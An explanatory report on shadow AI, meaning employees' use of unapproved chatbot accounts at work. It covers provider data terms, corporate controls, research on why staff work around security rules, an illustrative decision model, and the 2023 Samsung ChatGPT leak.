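# Shadow AI: employees' use of AI tools outside company controls

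## What counts as unsanctioned use, and what controls it bypasses

Shadow AI is the use of AI for work through a tool or account that the employer has not approved. The tool is usually a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which anyone can open in a browser, often for free. The name comes from shadow IT, the older and broader practice of using any technology for work without the IT department's approval. Companies protect confidential data with rules, contracts and monitoring software, and nearly all of that protection depends on employees working in systems the company knows about.

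For example, an account manager might have to summarize a long-running customer dispute by five o'clock. The customer file holds names, prices and two years of correspondence. The account manager opens ChatGPT in a browser, logs in with a personal email address, attaches the file, asks for a one-page summary and meets the deadline.

### Where the file goes

The browser sends the file to OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT. Depending on the account, ChatGPT may also save a separate copy in a file library, according to OpenAI's *Data retention in the ChatGPT macOS app*. In one version of the Mac app, a screenshot can start uploading before the user sends the message, so deciding not to send it may not prevent the upload. OpenAI and its service providers then store the content on their servers in the United States and elsewhere, and OpenAI may pass selected portions to contractors for labelling and safety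 work.

A managed account is one that the employer supplies under a contract with the provider. If the account manager had used one, the file would still have gone to OpenAI, but it would have been handled differently after that.

On a personal account, a chat stays until the account holder deletes it. OpenAI then erases it within 30 days, unless it has already separated the content from the person's identity or has security or legal grounds to keep it. OpenAI has had to explain to its customers one court order on chat retention, which arose from data demands by The New York Times. The copy of a file in the file library may need to be deleted separately, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Managed accounts don't necessarily keep data for less time. ChatGPT Business and Enterprise also keep chats until the user deletes them by default, but Enterprise workspace owners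 can set their own retention period, according to OpenAI's *Data governance and compliance*. The employer of the account manager with the private login can't set a retention period, and can get the file deleted only by asking the employee to do it.

Personal and business accounts differ most plainly in whether OpenAI can train on their content by default. On the Free, Plus and Pro plans, permission to train on conversations is on by default, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. An employee can switch it off, but only for new conversations. Even then, giving an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down allows OpenAI to train on the whole conversation, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. OpenAI does not train on content from business plans unless the organization opts in. The customer's prices will not necessarily appear in a stranger's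 chat. OpenAI reserves the right to train on content from personal accounts, and it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data. But the employer has no obvious way to find out whether this particular file was used.

People may also read the file. OpenAI allows a limited number of staff and contractors to open content from personal accounts to investigate abuse or security incidents, answer support requests, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. It logs this access and asks users not to enter sensitive information they would not want reviewed. Content from managed accounts is not used for training by default, which should rule out access for model improvement, but someone at the provider could still see the file during a legal matter or abuse investigation.

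Records of chatbot use may matter more to the employer than any of this. OpenAI offers organizations single sign-on, which ties each chatbot login to the company's staff directory. TechRadar's *OpenAI is giving businesses more control over ChatGPT Enterprise* reports that enterprise customers can also obtain a time-stamped record of conversations and uploaded files for audits. A company with those records can work out months later which customers' files went into the chatbot. If an employee uses a personal account, the provider gives the company no such record, and the employee keeps the conversations after resigning.

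### Five situations that often go under one name

*From Shadow IT to Shadow AI* (Mario Silic, Dario Silic and Kathrin Kind-Trüller, 2025) defines shadow AI as "the unsanctioned use of AI systems outside approved governance frameworks". *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a paper on finding unapproved AI software on company computers, adopts this wording. IBM's *What is shadow AI?* (Krantz, Jonker and McGrath, 2024) defines it as use without the IT department's formal approval or oversight. The first definition is broader, since a governance framework can include rules about data and purposes as well as a list of tools. This breadth makes shadow AI harder to count, because the definition covers very different behaviour. The five situations below are sorted by the narrower test of whether the employer approved the tool and the account.

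| Situation | Example | Shadow AI in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Approved tool, managed account | The account manager uses the company's ChatGPT workspace | No |
| Approved tool, personal account | The company pays for ChatGPT, but the account manager uses a private login | Yes, because the employer did not approve the account |
| Tool that no policy mentions | A team tries a new transcription service | Yes, although nobody breaks a rule |
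| Prohibited tool | An employee uses a chatbot that the company has banned | Yes, and the employee breaks a rule |
| Forbidden data in an approved tool | An employee puts health records into the company's workspace against its data rules | No, but the employee breaks a data rule |

Unsanctioned use is easiest to miss when an employee uses an approved tool through a personal account, because the screen looks much the same and the employee can truthfully report using the approved product. *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026) defines "bring your own AI" by the use of a personal account, and treats it as a distinct form of shadow AI in which employees work outside the company's identity and security systems.

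Use of AI tools that no company policy mentions is hard to survey consistently. Researchers will miss it if they ask whether staff have broken company policy, but will count it if they ask whether staff bring their own tools.

Putting forbidden data into an approved tool is the most debatable exclusion. In an interview for *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026), a leader at an Australian infrastructure operator described staff using "approved technology with data they have approved access to" in ways that nobody had assessed. That could well count as shadow AI under Silic and colleagues' wording. Keeping it separate is useful in practice because a company can hope to draw staff away from personal accounts by offering a good managed one, but a better tool won't help an employee who does not know that health records are off limits.

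### What each control covers

Most companies start with a written policy. David Kuo, an executive director at Wells Fargo, advised leaders in Communications of the ACM's *The Real Significant Threat of Shadow AI* to document the AI tools they want staff to use, alongside a data strategy that sets out what data can be used. The account manager can learn what the company expects from such a policy, but the company can't use it to find out what the account manager did.

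An approval procedure requires security, legal or purchasing staff to examine a tool's provider before employees use the tool. These staff see only the tools that somebody submits for approval. If their answer takes three weeks, the procedure has little influence on an employee whose summary is due that afternoon.

A secure web gateway, which filters a company's web traffic, can block connections to particular AI sites. A cloud access security broker, which sits between staff and cloud services, can also apply rules when someone sends a document with a confidentiality label to an outside AI tool, as Bello and Hastings describe. These systems can show security staff who connected to which service, but a service's address doesn't always reveal whether someone is using a personal or company account. The catalogue of AI services that Canale and Soulis compiled lists separate addresses for the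 personal and business plans of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, but not for those of ChatGPT. A filter that relied only on addresses therefore couldn't distinguish a private ChatGPT login from the company's workspace.

Data loss prevention (DLP) software inspects text and files as they leave a laptop, a mail system or a web gateway. When it detects something sensitive, it can alert the security team, ask the employee for a justification or stop the transfer. One organization in the study by Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues reported more than 1,300 DLP events in a month, while a leader at another said that such monitoring works only "to some extent". The number of events doesn't show how well the monitoring works, because an event means only that something matched a rule, and the match could be a serious leak or a false alarm. The software may also miss a strategy memo that contains none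 of the patterns it checks for, even though leaking the memo can do more damage than leaking a list of card numbers.

Identity management determines which employees can open which systems and data. It does not control accounts that employees create with private email addresses. Bello and Hastings point out that tighter permissions still help indirectly, by reducing the amount of valuable material anyone can copy out. That would not have helped here, because the account manager needed the customer file to do the job.

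### Why some use escapes all of them

These controls apply to things the company manages, such as its laptops, network and staff directory. A personal phone on a mobile connection is outside all of them. "Everybody has Gemini on their phone", one of the Australian interviewees said, and several feared that strict blocking would push staff onto personal devices, where the company couldn't see the use or talk to them about it. A personal account on a work laptop is partly covered. Software on the laptop may record the visit or the upload, but the conversation stays in the employee's account, and the employee chooses the settings.

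AI features inside approved software also escape company controls, but they do so while passing every check. The company has reviewed the product, staff log in with managed accounts, the web filter permits the address, and the data is already there. The vendor then adds an assistant that can read that data. Interviewees told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that vendors were in effect turning such features on themselves, leaving security teams trying to catch up. These features fit badly with any definition of shadow AI, because no employee bypassed a control and the employer approved the software before the feature was added. Whether they count depends on what the employer approved. An employer that approved the whole product has arguably accepted the assistant too, unlike one that approved only a particular use.

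The same interviews revealed a less expected gap: some system administrators have the technical rights to install whatever they like, and did so without asking.

Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues spoke to 32 people, most of them senior leaders, at 27 communications, energy and water organizations between December 2025 and April 2026. Participants could describe what their monitoring showed them but had to guess at the rest, so their accounts are better evidence of how controls fail than of how often they fail.

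### From shadow IT to chatbots to agents

Employees were bypassing central IT departments long before chatbots. In March 1983, *PC* magazine reported that BankAmerica staff had begun buying personal computers in late 1981 and charging them as office supplies, because the data-processing budget did not provide for them. The purchasing department noticed the bills in the summer of 1982. The bank then set aside money for small computers and standardized on the IBM PC.

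Web services later removed even the need for a purchase order. *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 107 works available by 2018. It distinguished shadow IT, which a department keeps hidden, from "business-managed IT", which the department runs itself with the IT department's knowledge. The researchers reviewed saw benefits as well as risks in such technology. By the review's count, 35 of the works dealt with productivity gains and 35 with security and privacy risks.

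In their introduction, Klotz and colleagues also wrote that chief information officers (CIOs), the executives in charge of IT, "vastly underestimated" the extent of shadow IT, with a footnote to a news article. Later authors, including Canale and Soulis, repeat this remark as a conclusion of the review. A 2015 TechCentral.ie article with the same headline as the footnoted one, *CIOs vastly underestimate extent of shadow IT*, attributes the claim to Cisco, a maker of network equipment. In *Shadow IT and the CIO Dilemma*, Cisco compared IT departments' estimates with traffic on the networks of large customers between January 2013 and July 2015. The departments estimated an average of 51 cloud services, while Cisco counted 730.

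That is a measurement of real networks, and a gap that large is unlikely to be a counting error. Still, Cisco was selling an assessment service to close the gap, and the post ends by recommending it. A count of services also gives the same weight to a site that one person opened once and a site that holds the whole customer database. When Cisco later raised its figures to 91 estimated and about 1,120 actual services, CIO Dive noted that Andras Cser, an analyst at Forrester Research, put shadow IT closer to 30% to 40%. It seems safe to conclude that IT chiefs knew of far fewer services than their staff used. The multiple of fourteen or fifteen is not a sound basis for estimating AI use, because it comes from one vendor in one period.

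Chatbots spread unsanctioned use to people who had never installed anything. By spring 2023 Samsung had found its own source code in a public chatbot, and staff at some of the Australian operators were already using ChatGPT when the first policy was issued. Chatbots also changed the risk, because a file-sharing site stores what an employee uploads, while a chatbot provider may also reuse it. The chatbot also returns new text that can go straight into the company's work, along with any errors. Perozzo, Ravarini and colleagues (2025), in *From Shadows to Syntax*, describe this shift from worries about governance and data privacy to "ethical opacity and knowledge erosion".

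An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions, such as running commands or editing files, and other software carries them out. An employee using a chatbot chooses what to paste, but agents of the kind that Canale and Soulis studied run on the employee's own computer with the employee's permissions, so an agent could open the customer folder without anyone attaching a file. Many of these agents do not go through a chatbot's web page, and those that use a model stored on the laptop may produce no outside traffic, which is one reason Canale and Soulis could only partly detect them. The leaders whom Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed reported no unapproved agents in their organizations. They may be right about water and energy companies in early 2026, but the monitoring they described checks mainly for visits to AI sites and for uploads, and an agent can work without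 producing either.

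## Why staff go around a control: theories and models

Researchers were studying why employees ignore security rules long before shadow AI existed. Most of their evidence concerns passwords, memory sticks and hospital computers, but it applies reasonably well to shadow AI. In both cases, employees have a task to finish, a rule that gets in the way and a quicker route that probably nobody will notice. The simplest explanation is that staff go around a control when the approved route is slower. Much of the research supports this, but some of it suggests that staff would keep using personal accounts even if the approved tool were just as fast.

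### Effort that runs out

For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed the burden of a rule against its benefits to themselves and the company. The researchers concluded that each employee has a compliance budget, a limited amount of effort they will put into following security rules, and that compliance falls once they pass that threshold.

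All the company's rules draw on the same budget. In a later set of slides, *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, Sasse adds that the burden an employee perceives matters more than the burden a researcher could measure, and that it builds up from task to task. One of Sasse's examples is 30 minutes a day spent logging in and two hours a month spent updating passwords. Pelican Crossing's *Human factors* (2009), a column on the same research, notes that the burden also varies between people and over time.

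A two-minute form asking what data an employee is about to give a chatbot may therefore look trivial to the security team that wrote it but be too much for someone who has already dealt with four password prompts that morning. The company could shorten the form, but removing some of the password prompts might work just as well. Seventeen interviews are enough to show that people think about rules this way, but not how large the budget is or whether compliance drops suddenly or gradually.

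*So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) reached a similar conclusion mostly by arithmetic. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, considered ordinary internet users who ignore advice about passwords and fraudulent websites. If an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim spends ten hours clearing up, the average loss is six minutes per user a year, or just under one second a day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow uses up more time than it saves, even if it works perfectly.

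In general, a user gains from a piece of advice only if

ΔCost < Δp × H

where ΔCost is the effort of following the advice, Δp is the reduction in the chance of becoming a victim, and H is the harm a victim suffers. For phishing, in which criminals imitate a site such as a bank's, Herley put the share of victims at 0.37% a year. A user who spent a minute a day checking web addresses would give up 365 minutes a year to avoid an expected loss of about 2.2 minutes.

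The users in Herley's examples also had little money at stake. US rules generally limited a customer's liability to $50 if they reported the loss within two days, and several large banks promised to cover the full loss. The banks therefore got most of the financial benefit of the users' work.

An employee is in a similar position. The account manager with the customer dispute spends the extra minutes, while the company and its customers suffer if the file leaks. If a minute of an employee's time is worth $1, a rule that takes 1,000 employees a minute a day costs the company about $230,000 over 230 working days. The rule is still worthwhile for the company if it prevents an expected loss of $1 million a year. So a rule can be good for the company even when following it isn't worth the effort for any individual employee. Herley's argument explains why staff ignore such a rule, but it doesn't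 show that the company was wrong to write it.

### Staff who make their own security rules

Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, analysed interviews with 118 employees of a multinational company in the United States and Britain. All 118 knew the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it, but many still broke the rules. Forty-seven said following a security procedure slowed their work, 38 said slow IT support sometimes forced them to find their own solutions, and 53 had seen a security mechanism block a task. One person who joined a team waited about four months for access to its systems, using colleagues' logins in the meantime, and got it shortly before leaving.

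When these employees found a rule unworkable, they made their own substitute, which the researchers called "shadow security". One employee who had no encrypted memory stick copied files onto an ordinary one and deleted them afterwards. Thirty-seven wrote down passwords they rarely used and took some care to keep the paper safe.

Such substitutes protect against the risks the employee understands. Kirlappos and colleagues point out that deleting a file from a memory stick doesn't stop an attacker from recovering it. Similarly, an account manager might change the customer's name to "Client A" before uploading two years of correspondence to a chatbot. The prices, dates and details of the dispute would still be there, and a competitor could probably work out who Client A is.

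These interviews give the speed explanation some of its best support. Nineteen employees said they had behaved securely because it took little effort or was part of another routine. In one new part of the office, for example, staff would have no fixed desks, so nobody could leave papers out overnight. But more people complained about blocked tasks than about slow ones, and making an approved chatbot faster won't help an employee whose file it doesn't accept.

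The employees volunteered through a company newsletter, with encouragement from the head of information security, so they may have cared more about security than their colleagues did. The counts are useful for identifying recurring problems but unreliable for estimating how many people in the whole workforce had them.

Koppel, Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, found similar behaviour under greater pressure. They interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers and spoke to 19 security and IT specialists. Workarounds, meaning ways of finishing a task that avoid an obstructive rule or system, were normal. Whole hospital units shared one password and taped it to the device. In one hospital, clinicians put styrofoam cups over the sensors meant to log them out when they walked away. In another, the most junior member of the team had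 to keep pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard to keep the computers logged in.

One physician used a dictation system that logged users out after five minutes, and logging back in took a minute. The physician estimated that logging back in took up almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day, which works out to about one login every nine minutes.

Some workarounds help patients and others harm them, which is why *Workarounds Emerging From Electronic Health Record System Usage* calls them "double-edged swords." A clinician who overrides an alert may get an urgent drug to a patient sooner. But Koppel and colleagues describe a doctor who couldn't find a drug in the hospital's ordering system and typed it into a free-text box instead. Nobody saw the order, and the patient lost half their stomach.

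The hospital findings are mainly useful as a guide to what happens when the people who design a control haven't watched the work it interrupts. Koppel and colleagues concluded that they had to observe the clinicians and talk to them, because computer logs alone could not have shown what was going on. The findings are a poor guide to how often office staff break rules, since an office worker summarizing a dispute can't claim that a life depends on it.

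### How a breach becomes normal

Clinicians often taught these workarounds to newcomers as correct practice. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for how a group comes to treat departures from a rule as normal because nothing bad has followed. The idea came from Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, after rubber seals called O-rings failed to hold back hot gas.

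NASA had known about the O-ring problem for years before the Challenger disaster. Engineers tried repeated fixes, the shuttle kept returning safely, and NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Vaughan's publisher, the University of Chicago Press, describes this as a drift in which people slowly reclassify things from "not okay" to "okay".

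Vaughan used "normalization of deviance" to describe a danger that NASA accepted openly, through its own formal reviews, though people now use the phrase for all sorts of secret rule-breaking. The sociologist told Davies (1996), in *Risk in the rules*, that the original plan was to write about managers who broke safety rules, but their actions turned out to be consistent with NASA's rules. The idea therefore fits a team that shares its favourite prompts in a group chat, with the manager joining in, better than it fits an employee who hides a personal chatbot account from the boss. Banja (2010), in *The normalization of deviance in healthcare delivery*, argues that even flagrant breaches of medical standards can become normal in this way and persist for years.

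In one respect, chatbots make this pattern easier to fall into. NASA's engineers could examine the seals when a shuttle came back. An employee who pastes a contract into a personal account gets a good summary but no sign of what happened to the contract. After a hundred uploads the practice may feel safe, although the employee has learned almost nothing about the risk. A team that began using personal accounts because the approved tool was slow may then keep using them after the company has fixed the tool.

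People also need to feel comfortable with what they are doing. Criminologists call the excuses that make a breach feel acceptable "neutralization", and Silic, Barlow and Back (2017) applied the idea to shadow IT. Schrenker, in the trade magazine 24x7, quotes excuses that Banja collected from health workers, including "The rules are stupid and inefficient!" and "The rules don't apply to me. You can trust me". The employee with the unencrypted memory stick told the interviewers that the method "isn't perfect" but was quicker and easier than following the policy. An account manager might say that the file wasn't very confidential, or that the boss wanted the summary by five.

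It is hard to know how much these excuses matter, because researchers usually hear them after the breach. If the excuse comes first and makes the breach possible, a company could prevent some breaches by answering it, for example by showing staff what a supposedly harmless customer file contains. But if people break the rule because of the delay and find a reason afterwards, answering their excuses will change the reasons they give more than their behaviour.

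### Hidden use as a source of discovery

Waters-Lynch, Allen, Potts and Berg (2024) take a more favourable view. In their theory of "shadow user innovation", employees who try out AI without permission are a source of discovery. There is a good case for this, because nobody knows in advance which jobs a chatbot will do well in an insurance office, and a claims handler is in a better position than the IT department to find out.

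The claims handler may also have good reasons to keep quiet. If a two-hour report now takes 20 minutes, telling the manager could bring a reprimand or five more reports to write. If the handler says nothing, the company bears the risk to its data without learning the method. Bello and Hastings cite the theory, among other work, to argue that a ban without a usable alternative tends to make staff hide experiments they would otherwise run openly.

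A fast approved tool would only partly solve this problem. If the company allows it only for a fixed list of tasks, people with new ideas will still have a reason to try them elsewhere. If employees expect to be given more work when they finish faster, they may keep their methods secret even on the approved tool. But hidden experiments also produce bad methods, which colleagues can't correct because they don't see them, so it is unclear how much a company loses by discouraging hidden experiments.

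### Where the researchers disagree

Kirlappos et al. and Koppel et al. both mostly blame badly fitting rules and think companies should redesign them. Vaughan and Banja give more weight to what a group has got used to. If they are right, a company may need to change a team's habits as well as the rule, because staff can keep ignoring a rule after it becomes easy to follow.

Researchers disagree more sharply about training. Kirlappos and colleagues list lack of awareness as one of three causes of rule-breaking, alongside rules that take too much effort and rules that staff can't follow at all. They also recommend security training for managers, since the three they interviewed had received none. Herley thinks that users often judge the risks better than the experts who want to educate them, and that the experts exaggerate by talking about the worst case instead of the average one. His argument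 seems more convincing for consumers protected by a bank guarantee than for employees with a customer database, because an account manager may judge the personal risk quite accurately but has no easy way to know how much a leak would harm the company or anyone else.

The evidence on penalties is mixed as well. *Cyber Security Behaviour In Organisations* (2020), a literature review, traces the case for them to a 1990 study by Straub, which suggested that stating penalties for breaking security policy improves behaviour. Later studies have challenged this. Kirlappos and colleagues also argue that a company can't discipline everyone if most of the staff break a rule, and that a penalty it never enforces won't deter many people.

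The hardest question may be what a company should do about a workaround it has discovered. Kirlappos and colleagues would treat it as a starting point for a better rule, and the theory of shadow user innovation implies the same. But NASA also adjusted its standards to fit what had worked so far. Suppose a company discovers that half its staff use personal chatbot accounts, sees that nothing has gone wrong, and changes its policy to allow them. It might be learning from its employees or repeating NASA's mistake. To tell which, I would want to know whether anyone had checked the provider's terms and the data involved, or had relied only on the absence of incidents.

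 It matters a great deal which of these the company did.

### A worked decision model

A small model helps to show when speed decides the matter and when it doesn't. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose that an employee uses a personal account in a given week if

n × t × v > p × F + u

In this formula, n is the number of tasks, t is the minutes the personal account saves on each, and v is the value the employee puts on a minute. The chance that the company notices that week is p, F is the penalty as the employee feels it, and u is any unease about breaking the rule. The terms v, F and u are in dollars.

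With four tasks, 25 minutes saved on each and $1 a minute, the gain is $100. A 1% chance of a penalty that feels like losing $2,000 is an expected loss of $20. The employee uses the personal account unless the unease is worth at least $80. If the company cuts the delay to 2 minutes a task, the gain falls to $8 and the employee uses the approved tool even without any unease. Without unease, the break-even point is a delay of 5 minutes a task.

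To get the same result through deterrence, the company would have to raise the weekly chance of detection to 5% or make the penalty feel like $10,000. Cutting the delay may well be easier. But small changes to the example can reverse the result, as the table shows. Unease is zero throughout the table.

| Situation | Weekly gain from the personal account | Expected penalty | Employee's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
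| Approved tool is 25 minutes slower per task | $100 | $20 | Personal account |
| Approved tool is 2 minutes slower per task | $8 | $20 | Approved tool |
| 2 minutes slower, and the personal tool's output is worth $10 more per task | $48 | $20 | Personal account |
| 2 minutes slower, and changing tools feels like a $30 nuisance | $38 | $20 | Personal account |
| 2 minutes slower on three tasks, and permission for the fourth would come after a deadline worth $300 | $306 | $20 | Personal account |
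| 25 minutes slower, with a 10% weekly chance of detection | $100 | $200 | Approved tool |

Better output matters whenever the company has bought a weaker chatbot than the one employees use at home, because saving them another minute won't make up for a summary they have to rewrite.

Habit is harder to quantify. In the table, the approved tool is better by $12 a week, so switching to it, a nuisance valued at $30, would pay for itself within three weeks. An employee who thinks only about this week won't switch. Many people don't calculate this at all and settle for whatever works well enough. *By revisiting security training through economics principles* (Bentham's Gaze, 2020) raises this point about employees' security choices.

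The assumption that every minute has the same value fails when there is a deadline. A 25-minute delay matters little to the account manager on a quiet morning, but at a quarter to five it means the task isn't finished in time. The company can therefore see an acceptable average waiting time even though people use their personal accounts in the few slow cases.

Strong detection can keep people on an approved tool even if it is slow. But an employee can reduce the chance of being detected by switching to a personal phone, though this is somewhat inconvenient.

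The other theories also fit into the inequality. As the compliance budget runs out, a minute of extra effort feels more expensive, and at $3 a minute even a 2-minute delay costs $24 a week, enough to send the employee back to the personal account. Excuses reduce the unease, and a team in which everyone does the same thing may reduce both the unease and the fear of a penalty. The possible damage to the company enters the inequality only through the employee's unease about it, which is the point Herley made about users and banks.

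The model also includes only two choices for the employee. The people Kirlappos and colleagues interviewed often chose a third, breaking the rule but taking some precautions of their own.

### A maturity model that assumes its result

Bello and Hastings model the company instead of the employee. They report that prohibition leaves the risk from personal AI accounts close to its baseline. Whether this is direct evidence that bans don't work depends on how they reached that result.

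One model places companies on five levels and gives each level a coverage score, which is the share of seven kinds of technical control that the company uses. These controls include data loss prevention, web gateways and access management. The score is 0 at the prohibition level, 1/7 at awareness, 3/7 at guardrails, 6/7 at integrated and 1 at optimized.

The second measure is a gap index, which represents how much of the protection in existing AI governance frameworks a company can't enforce. The writers of those frameworks had company-owned systems in mind, so Bello and Hastings assume that only a quarter of the protection still works when employees use their own accounts. That gives a gap of about 0.77 at the prohibition level. For every level, the formula is

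gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.9 × coverage score)

which comes to about 0.67 with one control, 0.47 with three, 0.18 with six and 0.08 with all seven.

Prohibition does badly because Bello and Hastings define it as a written ban with no technical controls. This assumption makes the coverage score zero, so the formula leaves the gap at its starting value of 0.77 however employees respond. A company that banned chatbots and also blocked them with a web gateway would have one control and a gap of 0.67. If it added data loss prevention and a system for finding sensitive data, its gap would be 0.47, the same as at the guardrails level.

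Bello and Hastings acknowledge much of this. They call the model directional rather than empirical, and say that coverage rises "by construction". They also varied the share of protection that still works from 15% to 40%. The gap at the prohibition level ranged from 0.63 to 0.86, and the order of the levels never changed. But the test doesn't make the ranking more credible, because the formula always lowers the gap when a company adds a control, so no value could have changed the order.

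The model also can't settle the question of speed. Bello and Hastings recommend making the approved tool the most convenient one, but they left approved tools and training out of the score because they had no defensible numbers for them. A company's gap index would therefore stay the same even if it gave every employee an excellent chatbot.

Canale and Soulis nevertheless cite the model to support the claim that prohibition alone doesn't solve the problem, and say the model "finds" the result. The claim may well be true, but researchers need a record of what people did after a real ban, such as Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT in 2023, to test it.

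## Samsung, 2023 to 2026: permission, leak, ban and return

In the best-known case of shadow AI, Samsung Electronics engineers put confidential code into ChatGPT in March 2023. Samsung had given them permission to use ChatGPT less than three weeks earlier, though people usually describe the case as employees using a chatbot without the company's knowledge.

Samsung Electronics has two main divisions, and they had different rules for much of this period. Device Solutions (DS) makes chips, while Device eXperience (DX) makes phones and home appliances.

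### Twenty days in March

The earliest detailed account is Jeong (2023), *Concerns turned into reality... As soon as Samsung Electronics unlocks ChatGPT*, an exclusive published by the magazine Economist Korea on 30 March 2023. It reported that Samsung had been blocking ChatGPT at work for fear of leaks. On 11 March the chip division, DS, lifted its block, while the DX division kept its own. DS wanted all its staff to keep up with the technology, which runs on the kind of chips DS makes. Samsung's leaders were enthusiastic too, and in February the company had held an online seminar about ChatGPT for all its executives.

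When DS gave permission, it also sent out a notice telling staff to be "careful about internal information security" and not to enter private information, according to a machine translation of the article.

Samsung then found three incidents in less than 20 days. One employee got an error from a program that downloads equipment measurements from a database, copied all the problematic source code into ChatGPT and asked for a fix. Another entered the code of a program that tracks defective equipment and yield, the share of chips that work, and asked ChatGPT to optimize it. A third recorded a meeting on a smartphone, transcribed the recording with Naver Clova, a Korean app, and gave the text to ChatGPT to write the minutes.

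Samsung warned staff that it could not retrieve anything they had sent to an outside server. It began investigating the employees involved and said it might block ChatGPT on the company network if the same thing happened again. It also limited each question to 1,024 bytes.

The limit allowed about 1,000 characters of code, perhaps 25 to 30 lines, or about 340 syllables of Korean, which take three bytes each in the most common encoding. It would have stopped anyone from pasting in a long program or a full meeting transcript at once. But an employee could still paste a program in pieces, and a secret yield figure takes up only a few bytes. The limit also made the permitted tool much less convenient for debugging, which is what the engineers wanted it for. Jeong doesn't report whether they started splitting up their questions or switched to their phones.

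### A permitted tool

In the two code incidents, employees entered forbidden data through a tool and account that Samsung had approved. These were data-handling breaches rather than shadow AI in the strict sense, which requires an unapproved tool or account.

Jeong doesn't report which accounts the engineers used. They may well have been personal, but DS had little reason to expect anything else. OpenAI announced only in late April that it would not train on business subscribers' conversations by default, according to Gordon (2023), in *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*. In March, DS seems to have approved a consumer product on consumer terms, with a warning to be careful.

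The meeting record is a less clear case. The third employee transcribed the meeting with Naver's Clova app before entering the text into ChatGPT, and Jeong mentions permission only for ChatGPT. If Samsung had not approved Clova, using it was shadow AI.

It is also unclear how explicit a rule the engineers broke. If "private information" meant personal details, the notice covered source code only through its general request to be careful. But Samsung treated the incidents as breaches, and an engineer at a chip company presumably knows that measurement code is confidential.

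Gizmodo's *Oops* mentioned in April 2023 that Samsung had lifted an earlier ban about three weeks before, and the AI Incident Database's *インシデント 768* gives 11 March as the date. Many later accounts leave out this permission. OECD's *Samsung Data Leak Caused by Employee Use of Generative AI Tools* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, presents the case as an example of "unregulated employee use", although Samsung had regulated the use, if only weakly.

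### What the case means for the speed explanation

Staff at DS leaked confidential code through ChatGPT in March 2023, even though Samsung had approved its use. They didn't have to wait for permission, and they could paste in as much as they liked until Samsung introduced the limit. The idea that controls fail when the approved route is slower than the unapproved one therefore doesn't explain this leak.

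This doesn't refute the claim, because a slow approved route can still cause failures elsewhere. But it counts against the more hopeful idea that a company can stop leaks by giving staff a fast tool. The DS engineers used the approved tool, as the decision model above predicts, but the model doesn't cover what they typed into the tool.

Kyung Kye-hyun, the head of DS, said in a lecture that June that an engineer with six years' experience had taken 60 minutes to write some code that ChatGPT wrote and checked in 10. The time saved probably does explain why engineers wanted to use ChatGPT. Someone could still defend the speed explanation by arguing that the engineers had a slower approved route, which was to fix the code by hand or remove everything confidential before asking. But if "the approved route" includes every careful way of doing a task, almost any breach will support the explanation,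 since being careful nearly always takes longer.

To prevent these incidents, DS needed either a service that was safe to give source code to or software that checked what staff were pasting before it left the company. Approving ChatGPT faster would not have prevented them.

### How a possible leak became an actual one

In April 2023 Clarke wrote in *ChatGPT leaking Samsung chip secrets is iceberg’s tip* that ChatGPT had "started sharing confidential information" and could reveal the meeting to anyone who asked. Clarke relied on the Taiwanese outlet DigiTimes, which relied on Korean media. Jeong's original article warns only that secrets entered into ChatGPT could reach other people. Clarke cites no conversation in which ChatGPT gave Samsung's information to a stranger.

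The code is also unlikely to have reached a stranger so quickly. ChatGPT did not search other customers' chats to answer a question. OpenAI would first have had to choose that conversation for training, then train and release a new version of the model. That version would have had to memorize the code well enough to reproduce it, and the stranger would have had to ask the right question. OpenAI's terms allowed it to train on the conversation, but there is no evidence that any of these steps happened. Jeong also went too far in reporting that the code had been entered as "learning data", because nobody outside OpenAI could have known whether OpenAI used it.

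The evidence does indicate that Samsung lost control of the information. OpenAI was warning users at the time that it was "not able to delete specific prompts", as Gizmodo noted. Losing that control is a serious problem for a chipmaker even if nobody ever reads the code.

The coverage also contained smaller errors. Tom's Hardware described the second employee's program as test patterns for finding defective chips, and the meeting minutes as a presentation. CIO Dive's summary is much closer to Jeong's account.

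Most of these articles are based on Jeong's, so they add little evidence. A Samsung official declined to confirm the incidents to Jeong, calling them an internal matter. The best support from the company itself is a memo from about a month later, reported by Gordon, in which Samsung told staff there had been a leak to a chatbot but gave no specifics. It is safe to say a leak happened, but the details of who pasted what depend on Jeong's reporting.

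### How far the ban reached

On 28 April 2023 Samsung sent DX staff a memo, which Kim (2023) quotes in *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools*. They could no longer use ChatGPT, Google's Bard or Microsoft's Bing chatbot at work, on computers, tablets or phones. Outside work they could still use these tools, but not with company information or personal information related to their jobs. Samsung threatened anyone who broke its security rules with discipline "up to and including termination of employment", according to Gordon.

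Samsung cited a staff survey from April in which 65% of respondents thought generative AI tools posed a security risk. The figure shows how many respondents were concerned, but not how many employees had used a chatbot or wanted a ban, and someone can believe a tool is risky and still use it every day.

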